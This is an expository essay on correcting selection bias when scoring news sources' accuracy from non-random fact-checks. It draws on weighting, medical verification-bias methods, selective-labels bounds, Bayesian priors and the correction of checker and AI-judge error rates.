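A few very high estimates offset many low ones. The usual confidence interval would be badly misleading here because it assumes that estimates cluster around the truth in a bell curve. In longer records, large weights tend to average out, but they may not if a run of bad results keeps pushing the checking probability down. An audit floor prevents this by limiting the weights. Gao and colleagues proved that the bell curve becomes a good approximation as the record grows, if there is a floor and the variability of the weighted results stabilizes.

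Many analyses don't cover this case. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, though some recent ones allow adaptive labeling. Zrnic and Candès's sequential method takes items in a fixed order. In *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), the analyst has predictions for the whole population from the start and can use each new label to decide which to collect next, which is closer to the situation of a platform with a complete list of a source's claims.

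Stopping rules cause another problem. If a platform recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every check and stops when it gets a result it likes, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the platform can recalculate as often as it wants and stop at any point.

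They tested their method on news headlines that people had labelled as real or as misinformation, using GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the AI judges. The method needed 616 human labels on average to estimate the share of misinformation, which was 55%, with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method, from *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, needed 742.

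Much of that disadvantage comes from allowing the newsroom to stop at any time. A newsroom that committed to 380 random checks and calculated one ordinary interval at the end would get the same width without using AI. Gao and colleagues also calculated only one interval in a simulation with a budget of about 2,000 human labels. Their method gave an interval 3.4 points wide. Uniform auditing with prediction-powered inference gave 3.7, and 2,000 random labels without AI would give about 4.4. So AI judges help moderately in this setting.

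The intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time in simulations where the judges were biased, made highly correlated errors or all failed on the same 8% of items. The guarantee comes from the random audits and doesn't depend on the judges' accuracy. But it assumes that the human labels are correct and that the mix of items stays the same over time, and a news source can improve or decline during the audits.

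### The same correction in medicine

Medical researchers have long used this kind of correction for verification bias. The method, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients with the same test result are equally likely to have the disease, whether or not their diagnosis was verified.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and to clear only 35 of 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

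Each biopsy after an abnormal scan stands for 100/75, or 1.33 patients, and each biopsy after a normal scan stands for ten. The weighted totals are about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 57%. The corrected specificity is 91%. The scan is therefore poor at detecting cancer and good at clearing healthy people, the reverse of what the unweighted figures suggested.

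The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five patients found to have cancer after a normal scan. It would be 63% with four such patients, 77% with two and 100% with none. Such differences can easily arise by chance in 40 biopsies.

The researchers then simulated a screening study with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. Only 10% of patients got the definitive test, and each patient's chance of getting it ranged from 0.6% for those with the lowest screening results to 34% for those with the highest. The researchers estimated how often a random ill patient would have a higher screening result than a random healthy one. The true figure was 75%, and chance would give 50%. Over 2,000 runs, the corrected estimates averaged 75.8%, but the middle 95% ranged from 57.7% to 86.0%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

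Verifying 60% of patients narrowed the range to between 71.3% and 78.6%. But when the researchers verified 60% and left out nearly everyone with a low result, the range widened again, to between 55.2% and 81.9%. The width of the range depended on how many missed cases the definitive test found, not on how many patients took it.

The same difficulty arises when measuring how well the software flags false claims. In the earlier example, it flags 92 of the source's 200 false claims, or 46%. Among checked claims, the share would be about 96%, because checkers cover half of the flagged claims and hardly any of the routine ones. The weights correct this on average, but each false routine claim that checkers find counts as 50, so the estimate depends heavily on how many they find. If they find 46 false flagged claims and three false routine ones, the estimate is 38%. With one false routine claim,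 it is 65%. There is about an 11% chance that they find no false routine claims, in which case the estimate is 100%.

### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't correct for a kind of claim that is never checked, because there are no checked claims of that kind to weight. Suppose the platform stops checking routine claims. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the source that is 80% accurate falls to 0.8%, which is low enough that someone might notice the problem. The Hájek estimate is 8%, which is correct for the flagged claims but easy to mistake for the source's overall accuracy.

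*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyses a prostate cancer study with nearly this problem. Of 403 men who had three screening tests, 221 were negative on all of them. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, because a computer program had flagged something on his scan. The Begg-Greenes method would apply his biopsy result to all 221, giving an estimate that either all of them had cancer or none did. Day and colleagues repeat the advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative, which is the medical equivalent of an audit floor.

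Weights can also be wrong because they leave out a reason for checking. Suppose the log for the main example lists a 2% chance of a check for routine claims, but checkers favour the ones that look false. They still check 18 routine claims, as expected, so no one could spot the mistake from the number of checks. But they find 12 true and 6 false instead of about 16 and 2, which makes the weighted score 61% instead of 80%.

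*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) seems to have a similar problem in its analysis of a needle test on 1,820 breast tumours. Doctors also used scans and clinical signs to decide which tumours to send for tissue analysis, but the Begg-Greenes correction used only the needle result. Of the 139 tumours with a negative needle result that were sent for analysis, 24 (17%) were malignant. The correction therefore counted 109 of the 632 unverified negatives as malignant. But doctors had followed up 472 of these with later scans and found only one cancer, whereas a 17% rate would mean about 81. Scans are less accurate than tissue analysis, but they are unlikely to have missed nearly all of these cancers. The correction reduced the needle test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%, which is probably too low.

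Very small probabilities can make an estimate useless even when the log is complete and accurate. If the platform cuts the chance of a check for routine claims from 2% to 0.2%, it can expect fewer than two routine checks, each counting as 500 claims. It has a one in six chance of making none, in which case the Hájek estimate is about 8%.

An extreme example from Khan and Ugander can be applied to a source that makes ten true claims. Nine have a 50% chance of being checked, and the tenth has a one in 100,000 chance. If checkers pick the tenth claim and four others, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the source's accuracy is about 1,000,000%, while the Hájek estimate is the correct 100%. But normalising helps here only because the tenth claim is true like the others. If it were false, the same five checks would give a Hájek estimate of less than 0.01% for a source that is 90% accurate.

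## Corrections when the reason for checking was not recorded

A newsroom may have checked claims for years without running a random audit or logging why it picked each claim. Its archive lists the claims, the verdicts and perhaps the editor who handled each one. If the editors chose claims on hunches, weighting can't correct the record, because the weights would leave the hunches out. Researchers can still learn something from such an archive with other methods, but each method needs an assumption to replace the missing reasons.

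### Contraction

The contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* tests how well an algorithm would decide whom to release on bail. It relies on courts that randomly assign defendants to judges. Each judge then sees a similar mix of people, so differences in release rates come from the judges. A judge's leniency is the share of defendants the judge releases.

The method has five steps:

1. Take all the cases of the most lenient judge, and set aside the defendants that judge detained.
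2. Rank the released defendants by the algorithm's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches a target release rate.
4. Count how many of those left failed to return to court, and divide by all of the judge's cases.
5. Compare the result with the failure rate of judges who really do release people at the target rate.

Suppose the most lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and the target release rate is 70%. The analyst removes the 200 released defendants whom the algorithm ranks riskiest, which leaves 700. If 70 of these failed to return, the algorithm's failure rate is 7% of the original 1,000 defendants. If judges who release 70% of defendants have a failure rate of 10%, calculated the same way, the algorithm appears to do better.

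This calculation uses only real outcomes, so it doesn't matter what the judges noticed but didn't record. The paper reports that the method was useful on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

But the 7% describes a joint decision, in which the lenient judge detains 100 people and the algorithm then detains 200 more. An algorithm working alone might release some of those 100. Suppose it would release 40 of them and 660 of the 900 the judge released, and that 64 of the 660 failed to return. Its failure rate is then between 6.4% and 10.4%, depending on how many of the 40 would have failed to return. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) therefore describes contraction as returning a single point from a range of possible values.

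Contraction also can't test a release rate higher than the most lenient judge's, and it is imprecise if that judge had few cases. The standard error of the 7% is about 0.8 percentage points with 1,000 cases, but would be 2.6 points with 100.

The comparison in the last step also needs a judge who releases defendants at the target rate. In *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis considers this the method's major drawback and proposes an alternative that works at any release rate. It estimates each defendant's risk from the file and assumes that all judges rank defendants by that risk and differ only in how many they release. The alternative therefore assumes that judges used only recorded information, an assumption contraction was designed to avoid.

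### Editors who check at different rates

A newsroom can use contraction if it assigns claims to editors at random. Suppose three editors each receive 1,000 claims from the same source, and 800 of each editor's claims are true. All three look for suspicious claims, but they check different numbers of them.

| Editor | Claims checked | Found true | Found false | Checked-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
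| Ana | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Ben | 500 | 330 | 170 | 66% |
| Cal | 800 | 608 | 192 | 76% |

To test whether a program would choose claims better than Ana does, the newsroom ranks Cal's 800 checked claims by how suspicious the program rates them and keeps the top 200. (The newsroom drops the least suspicious claims, whereas a court deciding whom to release would drop the riskiest defendants.) If 130 of the 200 are false, the program has found 30 more false claims than Ana with the same number of checks.

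If the program had worked alone, it might also have picked some of the 200 claims that Cal skipped. The newsroom can check those picks now. If there are 15, then 15 more checks will give the program's exact result for the claims Cal skipped.

It is essential to assign claims to editors at random. If Ana covers health and Cal covers sport, their results will differ partly because their claims do. An accident of timing can sometimes replace a formal lottery. Rambachan and colleagues mention studies that use the shift or day of the week on which a patient reached hospital. A newsroom could likewise use the duty roster, provided that the claims arriving on Ana's days are no more likely to be false than those on Cal's. The editors must also apply the same standard of proof, or their verdicts will differ for reasons unrelated to selection.

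### From the editors' results to the source's accuracy

Contraction tests a way of choosing claims, but the same three piles also put bounds on the source's accuracy. Cal found 608 true claims and left 200 unchecked, so between 608 and 808 of the 1,000 are true. Ana's pile gives a range of 10% to 90%, and Ben's gives 33% to 83%. Each pile is a random sample of the same source's claims, so all three ranges should contain its accuracy, apart from chance differences between the piles. Rambachan and colleagues, using a result of Manski's, combine such ranges by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The combined range here is 61% to 81%, the same as Cal's.

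Editors who choose claims differently can narrow the range further. Suppose a fourth editor, Dee, prefers to check claims that readers rely on rather than claims that look doubtful. She checks 750 and finds 680 true and 70 false, so at least 68% of the source's claims are true. Together with Cal's upper limit, this gives a range of 68% to 81%.

An analyst can get a single figure by extrapolating to an imaginary editor who checks everything. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) used New York City's bail judges, who were assigned to cases almost at random. They extrapolated across judges to estimate averages for all defendants, including those detained, according to Rambachan and colleagues. The more people a judge releases, the more closely the released group resembles everyone who came to court.

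Arnold and colleagues wanted to remove a form of discrimination that arises when people who would behave identically have systematically different data on file. They found that correcting their algorithms for the missing outcomes removed this discrimination and also made predictions of misconduct more accurate.

How well extrapolation works depends on how far it goes beyond the data and on the shape of the curve. In the newsroom, accuracy among checked claims rises from 50% to 66% to 76% as the checking rate goes from 20% to 50% to 80%. A straight line fitted to these points gives 86% at a checking rate of 100%, which is impossible given Cal's pile. A simple curve through the same points gives 79%, close to the true 80%. With only Ana and Ben, the newsroom could fit a line but could not tell that the trend was bending.

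*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) offers a different assumption, a limit on how often two judges would disagree about the same case. If several judges have decided the same cases, an analyst can measure how often they disagree instead of guessing. A newsroom could do this with little effort by sending the same 100 claims to both Ana and Cal and comparing their choices.

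### Limiting how different the unchecked claims can be

Many archives come from one editor, or don't name the editor at all. An analyst can then assume a limit on how much checked and unchecked cases differ. For cases that look the same on file, Rambachan and colleagues write:

overall rate = rate among observed cases + share unobserved × δ

Here δ is the rate among unobserved cases minus the rate among observed ones. If δ is zero, the labels are missing at random. If δ can take any possible value, the result is the worst-case range. The analyst chooses limits between these extremes, for example by assuming that rejected loan applicants are at most twice as likely to default as similar accepted ones. The researchers set limits directly on the outcomes because it is hard to reason about how hidden information affected decisions that other people made years ago.

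The earlier record of 40 true verdicts, 60 false ones and 900 unchecked claims shows how much depends on the limits. The source's true accuracy is 80%.

| Assumed rate of falsehood among unchecked claims | Source's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 4% to 94% |
| No higher than among checked claims | 40% to 94% |
| Between a quarter of the checked rate and the full rate | 40% to 80.5% |
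| Between half the checked rate and the full rate | 40% to 67% |
| The same as among checked claims | 40% |

The last two assumptions give the most precise answers, but both answers are wrong. Unchecked claims are false about a quarter as often as checked ones (15.6% compared with 60%), and an analyst would find no reason in the record to allow for so large a difference.

Liu and colleagues also get a range when they compare algorithms for accuracy and fairness without restricting how labels went missing. They get a range of possible frontiers, where a frontier is the set of best available trade-offs. This result covers only particular measures, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by equal rates of favourable decisions. Assuming overlap and labels missing at random gives them a single frontier for any measure. In the unrestricted case, the analyst must also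 assume the same missing labels for every algorithm in a comparison, because it would make no sense to treat an unchecked claim as true when judging one algorithm and false when judging another.

Researchers can use such ranges to test how strong the hidden selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third became loans, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. An applicant might turn down an offer after finding a better one elsewhere, which the bank's file wouldn't show.

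A credit score trained on the funded loans had an average squared error 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the others. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were up to 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Someone who knows the bank's customers would have to judge whether that is plausible.

Hidden selection also made it uncertain how well the score ranked applicants. If there was no hidden selection, the score had a 63.7% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. If unfunded applicants were up to 1.5 times as likely to default, that chance could be anywhere from 57.5% to 70.5%. In another test, the researchers built a score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default. Switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications if only the safest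 third of applicants got loans.

An editor who drops sources below 60% accuracy could test the decision to drop one the same way. The source in the table would reach 60% if its unchecked claims were false about 63% as often as its checked ones. Checkers who look for suspicious claims could easily produce a difference of that size, so the record is too weak to justify dropping the source.

A proxy that covers every case can replace a guess about δ. Rambachan and colleagues use a mortgage applicant's credit card record as an example. For claims, the proxy could be an AI judge. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of the checked claims and labels 10% of the unchecked ones false. If it is also right on 85% of the unchecked claims, between 5% and 25% of them are false, so the source's accuracy is between 71.5% and 89.5%. But checked claims are more suspicious than unchecked ones, so the judge's error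 rate may be different on the unchecked ones.

### Adding outside knowledge

Facts from outside the archive can also narrow the possibilities. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, model a patient's risk of disease as a sum of recorded features and a hidden factor, such as how ill the patient looks. The chance that the patient is tested rises with that risk, but it can also depend on other things, such as access to health care. Without further information, the model's estimates depend heavily on the mathematical forms the analyst assumed.

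One correction uses two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the overall rate of disease at a figure from public health research. The expertise constraint assumes that certain features affect testing only through the patient's risk. For example, of two patients with the same risk of cancer, the taller one should be no more likely to get a test.

In 200 simulated data sets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate, except that the expertise constraint didn't make the estimated importance of the hidden factor more accurate. The data came from the model itself, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

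They then studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. Balachandar and colleagues report that the model's risk estimates predicted diagnoses, and that the constraint made its conclusions more plausible.

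For a single source, the equivalent of prevalence is its overall accuracy, which is what the platform wants to know. The constraint is more useful for a group. Suppose an old random audit found that 80% of community newsletters' claims were true. If checkers have since reviewed 20% of the newsletters' claims and found half of those true, then 87.5% of the unchecked claims must be true, as long as the group hasn't changed. This corrects the group's average but doesn't show which newsletters are more accurate than others.

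In a system that uses trust scores, an analyst can't apply the expertise constraint to a source's reputation. The constraint assumes that a feature affects checking only through the risk of falsehood, but reputation affects how many of a source's claims get checked even when they are no more likely to be false. Balachandar and colleagues made similar exceptions for age, race, genetic features and socioeconomic status.

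### Letting experts fill the gaps

De-Arteaga and colleagues' method fills gaps in the data with the experts' usual decision wherever experts nearly always agree. They tested it on hotline data covering 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children. Filling the gaps made no difference to the model's overall performance on the real data, probably because workers would almost certainly turn away only a few of the calls. It helped on a partly artificial version of the data, in which the researchers had made such calls common and the workers' confident decisions correct.

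They point out that their method neither solves nor worsens the problem of hidden information. If information missing from the file leads experts to treat similar cases differently, the experts disagree, so the method leaves those cases unchanged.

Experts can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated experts with various shared biases. When labels were selective, the paper's version of the method did best in every case except the one the paper identifies as the method's failure mode.

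Agreement is also harder to interpret for claims than for hotline calls. A worker who turns away a call has judged that it doesn't need investigation, but checkers may all skip a claim because it seems true, because they never saw it, or because they think its source isn't worth their attention. In the opening example, checkers examined 10 of source B's 1,000 claims and found 8 true. B scores 99.8% if an analyst counts the 990 skipped claims as true and 0.8% if the analyst counts them as false.

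Another option is to ask experts about each case with a missing outcome. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had limited treatment or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Most of their estimates were 1% or lower.

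The researchers trained models that relied on these estimates to different degrees. The two models that used them also gave extra weight to patients known to have had a bad outcome. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a patient who recovered gets a higher score than one who didn't, and "squared error" is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

| Model | Ranking, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
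|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 88.2% | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| Moderate expert influence | 88.3% | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
| Strong expert influence | 88.4% | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The three models look the same when judged only by how they rank patients. But the first is far more optimistic than the experts about patients with unknown outcomes, and the third is badly wrong about patients with known ones. Predicting a 50% chance for every patient would give a squared error of 0.25, and predicting the average recovery rate of 68% would give 0.218. Even the moderate model's error is slightly higher than 0.218.

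Shen and colleagues stress that the experts' estimates may be wrong, so agreeing with them is not the same as being right. Fact-checkers could make similar estimates for claims whose evidence has disappeared, such as a description of a deleted video, but a real check is better if the evidence still exists. They should make these estimates without seeing the source's name, or the estimates may reflect the source's reputation.

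### How imputation can restore the loop

A cheaper approach is to let a model impute the missing labels, which means filling them in with predictions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, worked out how this distorts a comparison between two groups. In terms of sources A and B, their formula for the gap in accuracy is:

measured gap = true gap + (u_A × e_A) − (u_B × e_B)

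Here u is the share of a source's claims that nobody checked, and e is the model's average error on those claims, which is negative if the model underestimates their accuracy. In the opening example, both sources are 80% accurate, but 80% of A's claims are unchecked and 99% of B's are. Suppose the model is right on average about A's unchecked claims but gives B's a 50% chance of being true. The measured gap is then 0.99 × 30, or about 30 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. Errors can also hide a real gap if the model overestimates the accuracy of the worse source's unchecked claims.

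Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap is at most 5 points if the measured gap and the total effect of the model's errors are each at most 2.5 points. These errors are on cases with no labels, so the researchers estimate them by weighting cases accepted in any earlier round. This again requires overlap and labels that are missing at random, so their algorithm encourages exploration. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as one with access to every label.

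A model's performance on known labels reveals little about such errors. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) also studied cardiac arrest patients. According to Shen and colleagues, it found that different reasonable ways of filling in the missing outcomes led to substantially different predictions, even though the models did similarly well on patients with known outcomes. They also describe an older practice of counting every patient with an unknown outcome as not having recovered. Models trained that way mostly learned when doctors had chosen to limit treatment.

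A platform can make the same mistake with a distrusted source. Suppose checkers have investigated only ten of B's claims, all flagged by readers, and found four true. They have also checked 200 of A's claims, chosen at random, and found 160 true. A model trained on this record gives B's other claims a 40% chance of being true and A's an 80% chance. If the platform gives each unchecked claim the more likely verdict, it marks all 800 of A's as true and all 990 of B's as false. A's score rises to 96%, and B's falls to 0.4%.

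Valdrighi and colleagues instead draw each missing label at random using the predicted probability. This would leave B's score at about 40%, but the score would appear to rest on 1,000 labels instead of ten. An analyst who treated all 1,000 as real checks would report a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 15.5.

In either case, B's low score reduces its exposure, and few new checks test the imputed labels. Even a random audit may not help much. Suppose the platform labels each unchecked claim with its likelier verdict, then audits 62 of B's unchecked claims and finds 50 true. If it replaces only those 62 labels, B's score rises from 0.4% to 5.4%. A model retrained on the whole file would again predict that B's unchecked claims are false.

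To prevent this, the platform should mark imputed labels and never use them to train the model or count them as checks. B's score could then come from the 62 audits alone, which put its accuracy at about 81%.

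## Judgments that no correction removes: the starting score, the checker and the unit of trust

B's 62 random audits avoid the bias in its older record, but the platform can't use them to determine what score B should have had before the audits began, or whether the checkers were right. The results also depend on what someone decided to count as one claim.

### The starting score

Statisticians write a prior made of imaginary checks as Beta(a, b), where a is the number of true verdicts and b the number of false ones. After n real checks, of which t came out true, the score is:

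score = (a + t) / (a + b + n)

A designer who expects newcomers to be accurate might choose Beta(8, 2), while a more suspicious one might choose Beta(2, 8).

| Record | Score with Beta(8, 2) | Score with Beta(2, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 80% | 20% |
| 3 checks, all true | 85% | 38% |
| 62 checks, 50 true | 81% | 72% |

After n checks, the gap between the two scores is 6/(10 + n), so it takes 590 checks to shrink it to one percentage point. If the platform shows only sources that score at least 75%, the suspicious designer still hides B after all 62 audits.

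Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this kind of score for online traders, adding one imaginary good result and one imaginary bad one to each trader's record. A trader with seven good results and one bad one gets 80%. A trader with no record gets 50%, which they call neutral. For news sources, 50% may be far from neutral. If new sources are typically 80% accurate, a starting score of 50% is 30 points too low.

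Jøsang and Ismail also hold that a reputation is always one party's view of another and never objective. That is plausible for satisfaction with a purchase, but a source's accuracy doesn't depend on who is asking once someone has defined a claim and a standard of truth. A designer can therefore test a prior by auditing many newcomers at random, but still has to decide which newcomers resemble B. Suppose audits find an average accuracy of 80% for community newsletters and 50% for websites less than a year old, and B is both. The platform could look only at new community newsletters, but it may have audited very few of them.

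### Ranking sources with short records

Even with an agreed prior, a platform has to decide how to treat uncertainty when it ranks sources. Under Jøsang and Ismail's Beta(1, 1) prior, which the table uses, a source's accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding its lower bound and a 5% chance of exceeding its upper bound.

| Record | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 true | 80% | 75% | 84% |
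| 130 of 200 true | 65% | 59% | 70% |
| 8 of 10 true | 75% | 53% | 92% |
| No checks | 50% | 5% | 95% |

The lower bound favours sources with long records. It ranks the source with 8 true claims out of 10 below the one with 130 out of 200, which is wrong about a third of the time. The upper bound favours sources with little or no record, and puts the unchecked source first. The mean falls between the two bounds, but for short records it depends heavily on the prior. With a Beta(2, 8) prior, the source with 8 out of 10 would drop to 50%, behind the one with 130 out of 200, at 63%.

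*How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) advises web programmers to rank items by a lower bound, and *Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) offers a more flexible method that starts from a prior. *Ranking Items With Star Ratings* combines the two by adding one imaginary rating at each star level and then taking a lower bound. This suits a shop that wants reliable products ranked first. But where exposure leads to checks, the method gives items with short records less exposure, so they get fewer checks and their records stay short.

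A platform can account for the harm falsehoods do by setting a threshold on a claim's estimated probability of being true, without using a lower bound. Suppose showing a false claim does h times as much harm as showing a true one does good. Showing a claim is then worthwhile when its probability of being true is greater than h/(1 + h), which is 75% when h = 3. Only the mean estimate matters, however many checks it rests on. A platform that worries more about falsehoods can raise h. It needs a further reason to rank by the lower bound, such as a suspicion that its prior is too generous.

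The argument for using the upper bound is that the platform learns most from sources it knows little about. A comment in the forum discussion *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* adds that the value of showing an item again falls as more people read it without voting for it. A platform could use the mean to decide what readers see and the upper bound to decide where to send extra private checks.

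### Checkers who make mistakes

Checkers can also get verdicts wrong. Let s be the chance that a checker confirms a true claim, and f the chance that the checker confirms a false one. For a source with accuracy p:

measured accuracy = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A checker who confirms 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones scores an 80% accurate source at 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 78%. The same checker scores a 50% accurate source at 52.5%, so these errors slightly raise the scores of poor sources and lower those of good ones.

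A checker that demands more proof from a distrusted source might confirm only 70% of its true claims and 5% of its false ones. A source that is 80% accurate would then score 57%, even if the claims to be checked were chosen at random. Of the claims the checker rejected, 56% would be true, compared with 18% under the ordinary standard.

Rogan and Gladen worked out how to undo such errors in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the terms used here, their correction is:

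true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

With the right error rates, the correction turns both 78% and 57% back into 80%. It fails if s equals f, because the checker's verdicts then carry no information, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. It can also make a score less accurate. If the platform measures a checker's errors on trusted sources and applies them to the distrusted one, the corrected score is (57 − 10)/85, or 55%, which is further from 80% than the uncorrected 57%.

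Researchers now use the same formula for AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a set of items with known labels. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an analyst can reuse those rates for other AI systems only if the judge errs equally often on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that these rates stay constant as a limitation.

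Measuring the error rates separately for each group avoids that assumption but takes more labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tried this for recommendations of items that weren't in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, it had only three labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), separate corrections cut a measured gap between two conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7.

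The correction makes a score less precise even when the error rates are known exactly, because it divides the sampling error by s − f. With 62 audits, the margin of error is about 12 points under the ordinary standard and 19 under the stricter one. The distrusted source would need about 150 audits to reduce its margin to 12 points.

Hiding the source's name should remove any difference that the name causes, but other information can still influence people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed people the AI judge's verdict, which pulls their answers towards that verdict. A platform could measure the effect of a name by giving checkers 200 old claims, half of them true, and attributing a random half of each kind to B and the rest to A. The difference in error rates between A's claims and B's would show how much hiding the name could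 help.

But blinding can't remove every difference, since a village newspaper's exclusive stories would still be hard to confirm. The test also requires someone to decide which old claims were true. A panel of careful experts would probably do this better than one hurried checker, but it could also be wrong.

Critics and defenders of fact-checking disagree about how far to trust its verdicts. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers treat facts as unambiguous when they are often open to interpretation. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that their premises were flawed and that they had sampled organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also inferred from fact-checkers' agreement with each other that their verdicts are accurate. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology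 of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain the agreement equally well. Agreement between checkers with opposite political leanings would be better evidence, though they might still share other assumptions.

### What counts as one claim

Uscinski and Butler also complained that fact-checkers give a single verdict to statements that contain several facts. Suppose a newspaper reports that the mayor cut the library budget by 40% in March. The mayor did cut it in March, but by 4%. A checker who treats the sentence as one claim would rate it false, while a checker who separates the cut, its size and its date would find two of the three claims true.

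This choice can greatly change a score. If 98% of a newspaper's facts are correct, each article contains ten facts, and errors occur independently, only 82% of articles are free of errors. Either figure could fairly be called the newspaper's accuracy. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the factuality score of AI-written text can also change with the method used to split the text into claims.

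The error rates used in a correction have to be measured in the same unit as the record. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the patterns of failure in a customer-transaction system. If the judge also caught a fifth of individual failures, a reported failure rate of 10% would imply a true rate of about 29% to 56%. The paper gives this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured the share of failure patterns the judge caught, while the reported rate is the share of conversation turns judged to have failed.

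AI systems, like news sources, can inflate their scores with trivial truths. *Core* (2024) points out that an AI system asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating that Biden is a human. Removing repeated and uninformative claims prevents this but doesn't make the remaining claims equally important.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this with AI answers to 6,733 queries. They made a second version of each answer with the most important fact wrong, such as one stating that the solar system has nine planets. A standard score fell by only about 5% to 7%. When a question had a single correct answer, the AI's response contained about 22 small claims on average, and only about four were vital. Wanner and colleagues therefore propose scores that count only the vital claims, but they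 use a language model to choose which claims are vital.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest a similar remedy for traders, in which feedback on expensive transactions counts for more. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from earlier honest sales.

Someone has to decide how much weight each of a news source's claims gets. Suppose a source makes 100 claims, including ten about health. Three of the health claims and 77 of the others are true, so its accuracy is 80%. If each health claim counts as much as 20 others, its weighted accuracy is 47%. Audits can show which claims are true, but the weight of 20 reflects a judgement about harm.

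### One source, one topic, one period

A newspaper's score can be wrong for nearly all of its reporters even if it is accurate for the newspaper as a whole. If nine reporters are 85% accurate, one is 35% accurate, and all ten publish equally often, the newspaper is 80% accurate. Separate scores would be fairer to the nine and more useful to readers, but 62 audits would provide only about six checks on each reporter. The same problem arises when accuracy varies by topic. If two-thirds of a newspaper's claims are about sport and the rest are about health, 95% accuracy on sport and 50% on health also average to 80%, but a reader with a question about a medicine needs the health figure.

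Old verdicts may no longer describe a source that has changed its staff or owner. Jøsang and Ismail reduce the influence of old results with a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.9, the latest result has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. The weights never add up to more than 10, however long the record.

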